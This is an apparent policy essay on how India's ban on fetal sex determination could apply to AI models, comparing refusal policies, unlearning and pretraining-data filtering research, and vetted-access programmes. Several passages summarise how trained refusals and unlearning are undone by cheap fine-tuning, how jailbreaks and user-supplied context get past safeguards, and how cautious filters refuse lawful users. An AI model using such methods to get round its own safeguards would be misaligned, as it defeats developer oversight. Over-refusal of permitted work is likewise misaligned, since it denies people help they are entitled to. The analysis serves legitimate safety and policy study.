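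OpenAI replaced its Model Spec with a new version on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of applicable law in explaining the purpose of its strictest rules. But written rules describe what a developer wants, and the new version still acknowledges that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) notes.

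Tests in Indian languages would show how models respond to requests to determine fetal sex. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is a set of six benchmarks for Indian conditions, built on the UK institute's testing software. One measures whether models refuse unsafe requests in Indian languages, and another measures how well they resist jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. A good test for the PCPNDT Act would pair requests that include the same scan, one from a couple in Haryana and one from a couple in Madrid, in Hindi and Punjabi as well as English. A model that refused both requests would be no better at applying the Act than one that answered both, because the Act applies only in India.

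### Refusing worldwide, by location or by purpose

A developer could refuse to tell anyone the sex of a fetus, refuse only users in India, or ask users why they want to know. An invented example shows how the errors differ. It rests on five assumptions:

1. In one month, hosted models receive 100,000 requests to tell the sex of a fetus from a scan. Of these, 10,000 come from India and 90,000 from countries where the answer is legal.
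2. Of the Indian requests, 9,000 are forbidden and 1,000 come from doctors with a lawful medical reason.
3. When the developer's policy calls for a refusal, the model answers anyway 5% of the time. This is roughly the failure rate that Sharma and colleagues found for jailbreak attempts, and it could be higher or lower for scans.
4. The developer correctly places 90% of Indian requests in India, and wrongly places 1% of foreign requests there.
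5. If the policy depends on purpose, 60% of people with a forbidden request give a false reason that the model accepts. Another 2% of lawful users explain themselves badly, and the model treats their requests as forbidden.

| Policy | Lawful requests refused (of 91,000) | Forbidden requests answered (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 9,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 86,450 | 450 |
| Refuse users in India | 1,710 | 1,305 |
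| Refuse users who give no acceptable reason | 1,729 | 5,580 |
| Refuse users in India unless they give a medical reason | 872 | 5,922 |

Under refusal by location, the model would treat 8,100 of the 9,000 forbidden requests as coming from India and wrongly answer 405 of them. It would also answer the other 900, which seemed to come from abroad. In general, if the policy misses a share *h* of forbidden requests and the model wrongly answers a share *e* of the rest, the number answered is 9,000 × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × *e*]. Here *h* is the share of requests that seem to come from another country if the policy is based on location, or the share from people who successfully lie about their purpose if it is based on purpose.

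Location therefore works better than purpose as long as fewer people appear to be abroad than would lie about their purpose. That seems likely for ordinary couples, because a lie takes one sentence and hiding a location takes at least a little effort. But the advantage would shrink if half of the forbidden requests seemed to come from abroad, because the model would then answer 4,725 of them instead of 1,305.

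Under the location policy, half of the wrongful refusals affect Indian doctors, who lose almost all access. An exception for medical reasons would help them, but it would need a check on who is asking. If the model accepted users' claims without checking them, the exception would undo most of the policy's benefit, as the last row shows.

Refusing everyone is the most effective policy against forbidden requests, but it also blocks many lawful answers. Compared with refusal by location, it blocks 855 more forbidden answers and 84,740 more lawful ones, or about 99 lawful answers for each forbidden one. About half of those forbidden answers would have been "girl", so the developer would refuse about 200 lawful users to prevent one such answer, and not every couple who heard it would seek an abortion.

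Most of those 200 would lose very little, since their own sonographer can tell them. Some people would think that loss justified if it saved a girl's life. But refusal would also hinder doctors abroad who are diagnosing sex-linked diseases, and it would impose India's rule on countries that have rejected it, such as South Korea. A developer may choose this for its own product, but India would have a weak case for demanding it.

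Refusal by location is the most reasonable of these policies for hosted models. Companies already limit their services by country. An Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 bars all use of Claude in some regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Blocking one kind of question in one country is a much smaller restriction, but the developer must recognise the question as well as the country.

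### A refusing model and a silent doctor

A model doesn't gain from a 25,000-rupee payment, tire of refusing, or risk losing patients to a nearby clinic. But it may have only an internet address to suggest where the user is, while a doctor in Punjab knows that the patient is in India. A doctor can also use the sex of the fetus to diagnose haemophilia while withholding it from a family with no medical need to know, a distinction that a model cannot make if it refuses every question about fetal sex in India.

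A model also has no licence to lose, and its developer may never find out that it answered. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that the company's rules do not replace users' legal and professional duties and that users who break them may lose access, so the penalty falls on the user. To make the developer a gatekeeper in the Act's sense, India would have to penalise the company when its model answers, perhaps according to how often the model fails a regular test.

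A couple refused by one model still has the picture and can give it to an open-weight model. The UK institute found that people can cheaply remove trained refusals from such models with basic techniques, and whoever runs the model can switch off any separate filter.

The institute argues that strong safeguards on the best hosted models are still worth having because they give society time to prepare before open models catch up. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. For fetal scans that gap may already be gone, since a fine-tuned open-weight model has outscored GPT-5 on the Fetal-Gauge questions.

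## Experiments on removing a capability from a model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, but if the model never learned to read fetal sex, they would first have to teach it. Bharadwaj KSS, founder of the Indian radiology-AI company Endimension Technology, made a similar argument to South First in February 2026. He said users cannot extract what a program was not designed to reveal, because an AI tool will not give an output that it is "not trained or permitted" to give.

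A model that is not permitted to identify fetal sex is very different from one that was not trained to do it. Bharadwaj compared AI tools to doctors, who may know the sex of a fetus but are not allowed to disclose it. That comparison fits a model that refuses to answer but still has the skill.

His claim comes closest to being true of a program with one fixed output, such as the age of the fetus in days, because a clinic that uses it cannot ask for anything else. But someone who has the program's weights can add a new output and train it, much as Frisch and colleagues turned a model trained on other pictures into one that sorts fetal scans by sex. The claim therefore depends on whether developers can keep a skill out of a model, or remove it, in a way that is hard to undo.

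### Filtering and unlearning

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large, general collection of material, then adjust it with much smaller sets. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so data filtering has to happen before that stage to be very effective. Usually a small program scores every document, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more of the forbidden subject but also more harmless material.

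Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set, for example fetal scans labelled by sex, and a retain set of things the model should still do well, such as measuring the thigh bone. The model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicted the right answer. If it gave that answer a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct answer. The simplest kind of unlearning adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

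*J*(*θ*) = *R*(*θ*) − *λ* × *F*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the model's weights, *R*(*θ*) is the average loss on the retain set, and *F*(*θ*) is the average loss on the forget set. The positive number *λ* sets how much forgetting counts relative to keeping. Because *F* has a minus sign in front of it, lowering *J* raises the loss on what the model should forget while holding down the loss on the rest. The computer gets there in many small steps:

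new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × ∇*J*(*θ*)

The gradient, ∇*J*(*θ*), shows how *J* changes with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step.

Loss has no upper limit, so a developer who keeps pushing *F* up can ruin the model's other skills. A very high loss also fails to hide fetal sex, because the question has only two answers. A model that is guessing gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If unlearning pushes the loss to 2.3, the model gives the right answer a probability of only 10% and will usually name the wrong sex. A couple who noticed this could learn the sex by reversing the model's answers. The developer should therefore aim for the loss of a model that is guessing.

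### The 2024 benchmark and relearning tests

Much of the later research builds on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology section consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The same team proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model so that the numbers it computes internally as it processes text shift towards a random direction when the text is about the forbidden subject and stay the same otherwise.

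Models treated with RMU can answer questions about the forbidden subject very poorly. To find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model on that subject and measure how much training it needs to perform as well as an untreated model. If it needs only a little, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

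Fine-tuning quickly reversed RMU in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A model whose biology knowledge had been removed with RMU matched an untreated model after 50 steps, where one step is one adjustment of the weights. Models that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps to reach the same level.

### "Deep Ignorance"

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from the full collection, and others from versions without biology that might help someone make a weapon.

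Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained two or more technical terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the forbidden subject. In the second, a program the team had trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology checked the flagged documents. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining collection. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

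The team first had to repair the WMDP questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing and only about 50% for their own unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop. They then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. Earlier methods, which treat a model after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, quickly wore off even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia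 articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from those articles.

A different weakness of the filtered models was that they could still read and reason about facts they lacked if a user supplied them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so the two methods worked well together. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and put the abstract in the prompt, every defence failed, including the combinations.

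O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, which did not help beyond filtering and often raised their scores on the forbidden questions.

The 10,000 fine-tuning steps take little computing power. Four runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that someone with suitable data and the knowledge to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

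O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that the main obstacle would be getting the data, since the WMDP questions and documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. That defence is reasonable for weapons biology but does not apply to fetal sex, because parents have already posted suitable pictures on public forums.

### Weights that a developer can delete

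Filters make mistakes, and a large model may learn from the few documents they miss. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed letting the model learn the forbidden subject only in a part of its weights that the developer can later delete. They tested this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss on dangerous biology was 0.182 higher than normal, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

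At Anthropic, Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further. They reserved a small part of each layer of a model for the forbidden subject and trained it in three ways, depending on what a filter had found:

- If the filter was confident that a text was about the forbidden subject, only the reserved weights could change.
- If it was confident that a text was about something else, the model had to manage with the reserved weights switched off.
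- If it was unsure, all the weights could change as usual.

At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The third group shows why this can work better than filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled texts on the forbidden subject mostly change those weights. In one test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. The unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, but the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million.

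The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method kept more knowledge of those related subjects, but training took 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

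These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They also expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to facts supplied in the prompt.

### The 2026 results

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This keeps the useful part of a web page that mentions a disease only in passing. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine and keep biology, which is closer to the fetal case than removing knowledge of weapons is. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed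 whole documents instead, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Filtering words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology, with no loss that they could detect in other subjects.

Filtering tells a model nothing about how to behave on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a push in the wrong direction. They removed medical documents from the training collection and trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. This is the *F* part of the unlearning formula, spread over the whole of pretraining instead of coming at the end. The results for their largest model, with about a billion weights, show how much each method did and what it cost:

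| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Added loss on general questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

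RMU reduced the model's apparent medical knowledge the most, yet undoing it took hardly more text than undoing filtering alone. Relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after filtering, and this ratio grew with model size, from only three for the smallest model. The result for suppression is the best evidence that a developer can make a skill harder to restore.

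Two million tokens is still very little text. It is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 300 research papers, and 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. The figure is not comparable with the 305 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance" because the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model, which itself had little medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a larger model on specific facts.

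Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do. The team left every viral protein out of the training data. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the difference was greater in larger models.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the skill at every size. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time, less than Manisha's husband agreed to pay for one illegal scan in the Jhunjhunu operation. The two smallest models had already recovered when the researchers first checked them.

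These models resemble a scan reader more closely than chat models do in that they learn to recognise patterns from specialised data, and the data that would restore the skill are public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of these experiments used models that nobody would choose for real work, but in October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. It kept the material on general programming (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

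Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The scores are in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026):

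| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the model was still very capable, breaking into software about four times out of five.

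There are two likely reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came too late to affect what it inherited from K3's pretraining. Finding a flaw in a program also depends partly on understanding programs, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. The comparison does not show how much each reason contributed. If the second matters most, a model that became very good at fetal anatomy might work out the sex even if its developer had removed the pictures that teach this skill.

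Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and it said the best closed models were still ahead. That standard makes sense for an arms race between attackers and defenders, but it would not help enforce the PCPNDT Act, because a couple could get around the ban with any model that can tell the sex of a fetus.

Any order from the Indian government would have the same timing problem. A developer could leave fetal scans out of pretraining only in its next model built from scratch, and people would keep the earlier models they had already downloaded.

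### Why fetal sex is a hard case

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove a model's ability to determine fetal sex. The experiments on removing knowledge of biology, medicine and hacking suggest that this ability would be harder to remove than any of those, but that conclusion rests partly on inference.

The first difficulty in removing this capability is that a model needs to learn so little to have it. Telling the sex of a fetus from a clear picture takes a single distinction, whereas weapons biology consists of thousands of facts that must each be learned separately. A simple program built by Kaplan and colleagues learned the distinction from 671 pictures on an ordinary laptop.

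A large model could plausibly learn to determine fetal sex from the few pictures a filter missed, though this is an inference. Rathi and Radford recall that an early language model, GPT-2, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. A filter like the one in "Deep Ignorance" relies on technical terms, so it would miss a scan that a parent posts with the words "It's a boy!" The developer would need a filter that examines the pictures themselves. At its standard setting, Borundiya and colleagues' program found about 86% of the genital regions in its test images. If a filter did equally well on their thousand forum pictures, about 140 would get through. Reserved weights might absorb some of these, though Shilov and colleagues tested such weights only on text.

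The skill also overlaps with ordinary anatomy. The experiments on medicine are direct evidence that removing a capability harms performance most on neighbouring subjects. With Glarou and Jaggi's best method, the added loss on biology questions was nearly four times that on general questions. Medicine is much further from most of biology than the genitals are from the thigh bone, which can appear in the same picture. How much worse a model would become at measuring that bone is untested, as is the opposite risk that it could still recognise fetal genitals from what it knows about the anatomy of children and adults.

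Doctors need this knowledge as well. K. Prabhakar Reddy, a past president of the Indian Radiology and Imaging Association, told South First that radiologists are legally and ethically bound to tell the gynaecologist the sex when a fetus has certain congenital anomalies or disorders of sexual development. If the genitals are ambiguous, doctors have to recognise it early to plan treatment. A model without the skill could not help them, and since a developer cannot remove knowledge in one country and leave it in another, doctors in Spain would lose that help too. The need is clear from medical practice, but nobody has measured how many diagnoses would suffer, and the number might be small with human specialists available.

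The last difficulty is that fine-tuning on a few labelled pictures might restore the skill. Fine-tuning has already taught an open-weight model other fetal-scan tasks, and it restored the skill missing from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. But no one has established how many pictures it would take to teach a model to identify fetal sex after a developer had deliberately removed that ability, and the consequences would be very different if it took ten rather than ten thousand.

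A medium-sized experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same medical images and text, except that one copy's data would leave out every picture and description that reveals fetal sex. They would test both copies on identifying sex, measuring the thigh bone and detecting genital malformations. Then they would fine-tune the filtered copy on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled pictures to find how many it needs to match the other copy at identifying sex. Suppressing the capability in a third copy during pretraining would show whether Glarou and Jaggi's result holds for pictures.

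### When the developer keeps the weights

The founder's claim is stronger for hosted models. Users cannot fine-tune a hosted model unless the developer offers that as a service, so they cannot do the small amount of retraining that restores a filtered capability in open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering can also help hosted models, because their safeguards sometimes fail. A user who gets past a refusal with a jailbreak still learns nothing useful if the model cannot tell the sex of the fetus.

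But couples could still supply the missing knowledge themselves. They could paste in a textbook paragraph on how to read a scan and a few forum pictures labelled "boy" and "girl", then ask which ones their own scan resembles. "Deep Ignorance" shows, using abstracts given to the model, that this works for written facts. Extending that result to pictures, which are harder to describe and compare, is an inference. A couple with a very clear scan might not need the model, since they could make the comparison by eye.

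Both groups of researchers suggest ways for doctors to keep access. O'Brien and colleagues would give a filtered model access to a restricted database for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues' method produces two models from one training run. The developer can keep the version with the reserved weights for trusted users and give everyone else the version without them. Restricting a database of labelled fetal scans would protect little, though, because the couple can find similar pictures online. Shilov and colleagues' method protects better, as long as the full version's weights never leave the developer and the developer can tell who is a doctor.

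## Access rules: who may use a capable model

A developer that offers one version of a model to doctors and another to everyone else needs a way to verify who is a doctor. Regulators already vet the makers of medical software, and AI companies have begun to vet customers who want to use their models for security testing. India apparently goes further for ultrasound and doesn't let even registered doctors use diagnostic AI.

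### Ultrasound software in India

Bharadwaj told South First that his company had explored making AI for ultrasound, but that regulators had told it clearly, "It is not allowed at all right now."

His account is the main evidence that such a ban exists. An official order is hard to find, and a complete ban would go further than the wording of the PCPNDT Act, which lets registered clinics buy equipment capable of detecting fetal sex. Officials may be turning applicants away without a formal ban because the subject is sensitive.

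Patients lose out under the ban on AI in ultrasound. Other countries use AI to find fetal abnormalities and to help less experienced operators, according to South First, and similar tools could bring specialist-level diagnosis to rural Indian clinics. The ban's benefit is doubtful, because a doctor holding the probe can often see the sex without software. The ban also restricts clinics that the state already supervises, but it doesn't stop families from showing a photograph of the scan to a chatbot. Reddy, the former president of the radiologists' association, suggested better monitoring instead of blanket restrictions.

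India treats cancer software differently. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), which regulates medical devices, has announced that AI tools that look for cancer in X-rays, CT scans and similar images need its approval before sale. A Chambers and Partners article puts them in Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. The manufacturer or importer needs a CDSCO licence to sell the software lawfully and must control quality throughout the software's life. It may also have to plan how it will test later changes to the algorithm. A hospital can buy the software from a licensed company.

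The same route could work for a program that looks for heart defects in fetal scans. CDSCO could license a version with a fixed list of outputs, none of which reveals the fetus's sex, and the PCPNDT Act could limit sales to registered clinics.

### Why device rules may miss a chatbot

Whether software counts as a medical device in India depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The definition covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, among other purposes. This definition has applied since 2020, and CDSCO issued its final guidance on 21 July 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026). BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO releases guidance document on medical device software* explains that the guidance reflects existing practice and adds no new controls.

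The manufacturer writes a statement of intended use. According to *The next frontier in medtech regulation*, Nishith Desai Associates' commentary on CDSCO's 2025 draft guidance, the statement must include the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users and the setting. The final version, *Guidance document on Medical Device Software under MDR 2017*, also has a section on the statement.

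A company that sells a program to help radiologists find fetal heart defects brings itself under the rules by describing the product that way. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot offers help with writing, programming and all kinds of questions. If a couple upload a photograph of a scan and ask the chatbot about it, the medical purpose comes from them, not the maker.

The regulator can still control some chatbots. According to the National Law Review, exemptions depend on what each function does, not on the product as a whole, so a product that also analyses images to aid diagnosis is likely to count as a device. Conventus Law adds that makers of mixed products should identify the regulated functions. CDSCO would have a good case for requiring a licence if a chatbot company advertised that its model could read scans, but a weaker one if the company never mentioned scans and the model learned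 to read them from broad training.

Even an app built only to determine fetal sex might fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, because sex is not a disease. If it did need a licence, the regulator would mainly check whether it was safe and performed as its maker claimed. An app that was always right would do well on that test, so the ban would still have to come from the PCPNDT Act.

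India's telemedicine guidelines come closer to keeping a doctor involved. They bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines, although a doctor may use AI for support and then speak to the patient directly. But the guidelines are part of the rules on doctors' professional conduct, so a medical council can discipline a doctor who lets a program advise patients but not a chatbot company, which has no medical registration. Telling a couple "it's a boy" also may not count as counselling.

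### One model, two levels of access

Developers have built their own licensing systems for hacking skills because the same ability lets a security team repair a flaw and a criminal exploit it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but filters passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Only a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. The filters were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, but they took effect in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

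Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. On 30 November, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced access for verified American public-sector security teams through a government cloud service.

Security workers apply through a scheme that the company enlarged in October. Its ordinary models block most cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges, and approved users face fewer blocks. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous:

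| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins and writing attack tools | Organisations | Staff background checks, and proof such as accreditation or certified testers | Up to 75 |
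| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Joint review with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications now take longer. By default, it keeps users' data to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

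A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. In one arrangement, called a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the results. Clients receive only the finished work and never query the model or see its raw output. A clinic could use a scan-reading model in the same way, giving the woman a report on the heart and placenta without letting her family query the model.

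OpenAI took a similar course in April 2026, when it began to rely less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026). In September it prepared to release its Astra model broadly but reserve the full hacking ability for a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

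OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but reducing them on Astra requires Red. A more specialised model, announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, requires separate approval, and the organisation using it must connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

To join Daybreak, individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. They must also pass an identity check. Anyone the check shows to be under 18 cannot join, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. A member who switches off the required security settings can lose access to Daybreak but keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account. Support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it.

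A vetting system can admit or exclude people incorrectly. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The company can correct such mistakes remotely, but Indian officials cannot do the same with a scanner that someone has already sold to a broker.

Nobody knows how much misuse these programmes prevent. The companies can count the applicants they reject, but they can't count how many of them would have attacked someone or how many used another model instead.

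### What vetting would add for fetal scans

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's security programme would help a radiologist. Approval under Anthropic's scheme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and a programme for fetal scans would need its own rules. It could at least start from good records, because India already registers its doctors and ultrasound clinics.

The earlier hypothetical example of 100,000 requests a month shows why it matters to check users' claims. Refusing users in India shut out nearly all the doctors who had a medical reason, and accepting any stated medical reason let many couples get access by lying.

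Suppose instead that the developer answers verified Indian doctors and applies the location policy to everyone else. Suppose also that verified doctors send 80% of the 1,000 lawful Indian requests, and that 2% of the forbidden requests go through a verified doctor willing to break the law.

| Policy | Lawful requests refused (of 91,000) | Forbidden requests answered (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse users in India | 1,710 | 1,305 |
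| Refuse users in India unless they give a medical reason | 872 | 5,922 |
| Refuse users in India unless they are verified doctors | 1,026 | 1,459 |

The dishonest doctors obtain 180 forbidden answers. The model also answers 14.5% of the other 8,820 forbidden requests, or about 1,279, because the users appear to be abroad or the refusal fails. Compared with refusing everyone in India, verification leads to 154 more forbidden answers and 684 fewer lawful users being refused.

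Even the figure of 154 overstates the harm, because a dishonest doctor with a clear scan can usually tell the sex, and many of these couples would have learned it without a model. The greater risk is that a doctor rents out a verified account to brokers. Limiting the number of users on each account and recording every request would help, since a small clinic that asked about fetal sex hundreds of times a month would stand out.

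### Reserving advice for licensed people

Some American legislators want to regulate what chatbots may say. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, New York's bill S7263 would bar a chatbot from giving a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a person. The bill covers the work of licensed professionals, including doctors, lawyers, dentists, psychologists and social workers.

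A New York bill would let users harmed by a chatbot sue its proprietor, meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it, for their actual losses, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful. No official would check chatbots in advance. The proprietor would have to disclose that the chatbot was not human, but a disclaimer would not remove the proprietor's liability. Developers that only license their technology would be exempt, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

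The bill is still pending in the New York Senate's Rules Committee, where it went on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The Senate's technology committee approved it 6–0 in February, StateScoop reported. On 4 March it reached the final stage before a Senate vote, and senators amended it in May. It followed almost the same path in 2025. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), identifies the professions by the articles of state law that license them.

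Dechert identifies narrower laws in Nevada (AB406), Illinois (HB1806) and Tennessee (SB1580). They cover AI in mental health care, not every licensed profession.

According to El-Yaouti's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* (2026), supporters of the New York bill want to stop businesses from misleading people seeking professional guidance. *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) agrees that a chatbot that invents a lawyer's licence number and gives harmful advice is a real problem, but argues that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins.

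That objection is serious, because a person who asks whether a rash needs treatment may have no doctor to ask, and a company that fears lawsuits may block useful answers along with dangerous ones. A narrow ban on models pretending to be doctors would avoid most of this problem, but it would not prevent fetal sex determination, since a model can tell a couple the sex of the fetus without claiming to be a doctor.

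Private lawsuits are a particularly poor way to enforce the PCPNDT Act. The New York bill relies on injured users to sue for compensation. A couple who correctly learn that they are expecting a girl got what they wanted and have no reason to sue. A couple who received a wrong answer might have a reason, but suing would expose their own offence. India would need a public authority that could test models and penalise the company without a complaint from the user.

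Chinmayi Sharma and other legal scholars have proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession. An engineer who built an unsafe product could then lose the right to practise, as a doctor can. Developers now face no such personal sanction. Licensing might also help an engineer refuse an employer's order to release a model without adequate safeguards.

Licensing engineers would fit fetal scans less well. A doctor knows which woman she is scanning, while hundreds of engineers may contribute to a model that none of them designed to read scans. If the model told a couple the sex of their fetus, it would be hard to decide whose licence to take away. An Indian licence would also matter little to engineers in California or Beijing, and people could fine-tune a downloaded model at home without one.

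### Compared with registering clinics

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who has no access | Main record | What a rule-breaker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic registration under the PCPNDT Act | Health officials | Unregistered clinics and unqualified operators | Form F | Liberty, medical licence, scanner and registration |
| Device licensing | CDSCO | Makers without a licence, who cannot sell | The maker's quality and test records | The right to sell the product |
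| Vetted access to hacking skills | The developer | People who fail the identity or professional checks | At Anthropic, usually the data from the user's sessions | The additional access |
| New York's S7263, if it passes | A court, after a lawsuit | Nobody in advance | Evidence from the two sides | Damages, and sometimes legal costs |

Vetted access can produce better records than clinic registration, but it leaves patients with somewhat less privacy. A doctor fills in Form F and can leave out what was said in the room, while a developer can store the doctor's question and the model's answer. Those records would have exposed the doctor who revealed the sex through the colour of a pen, if the doctor had used a model to determine it.

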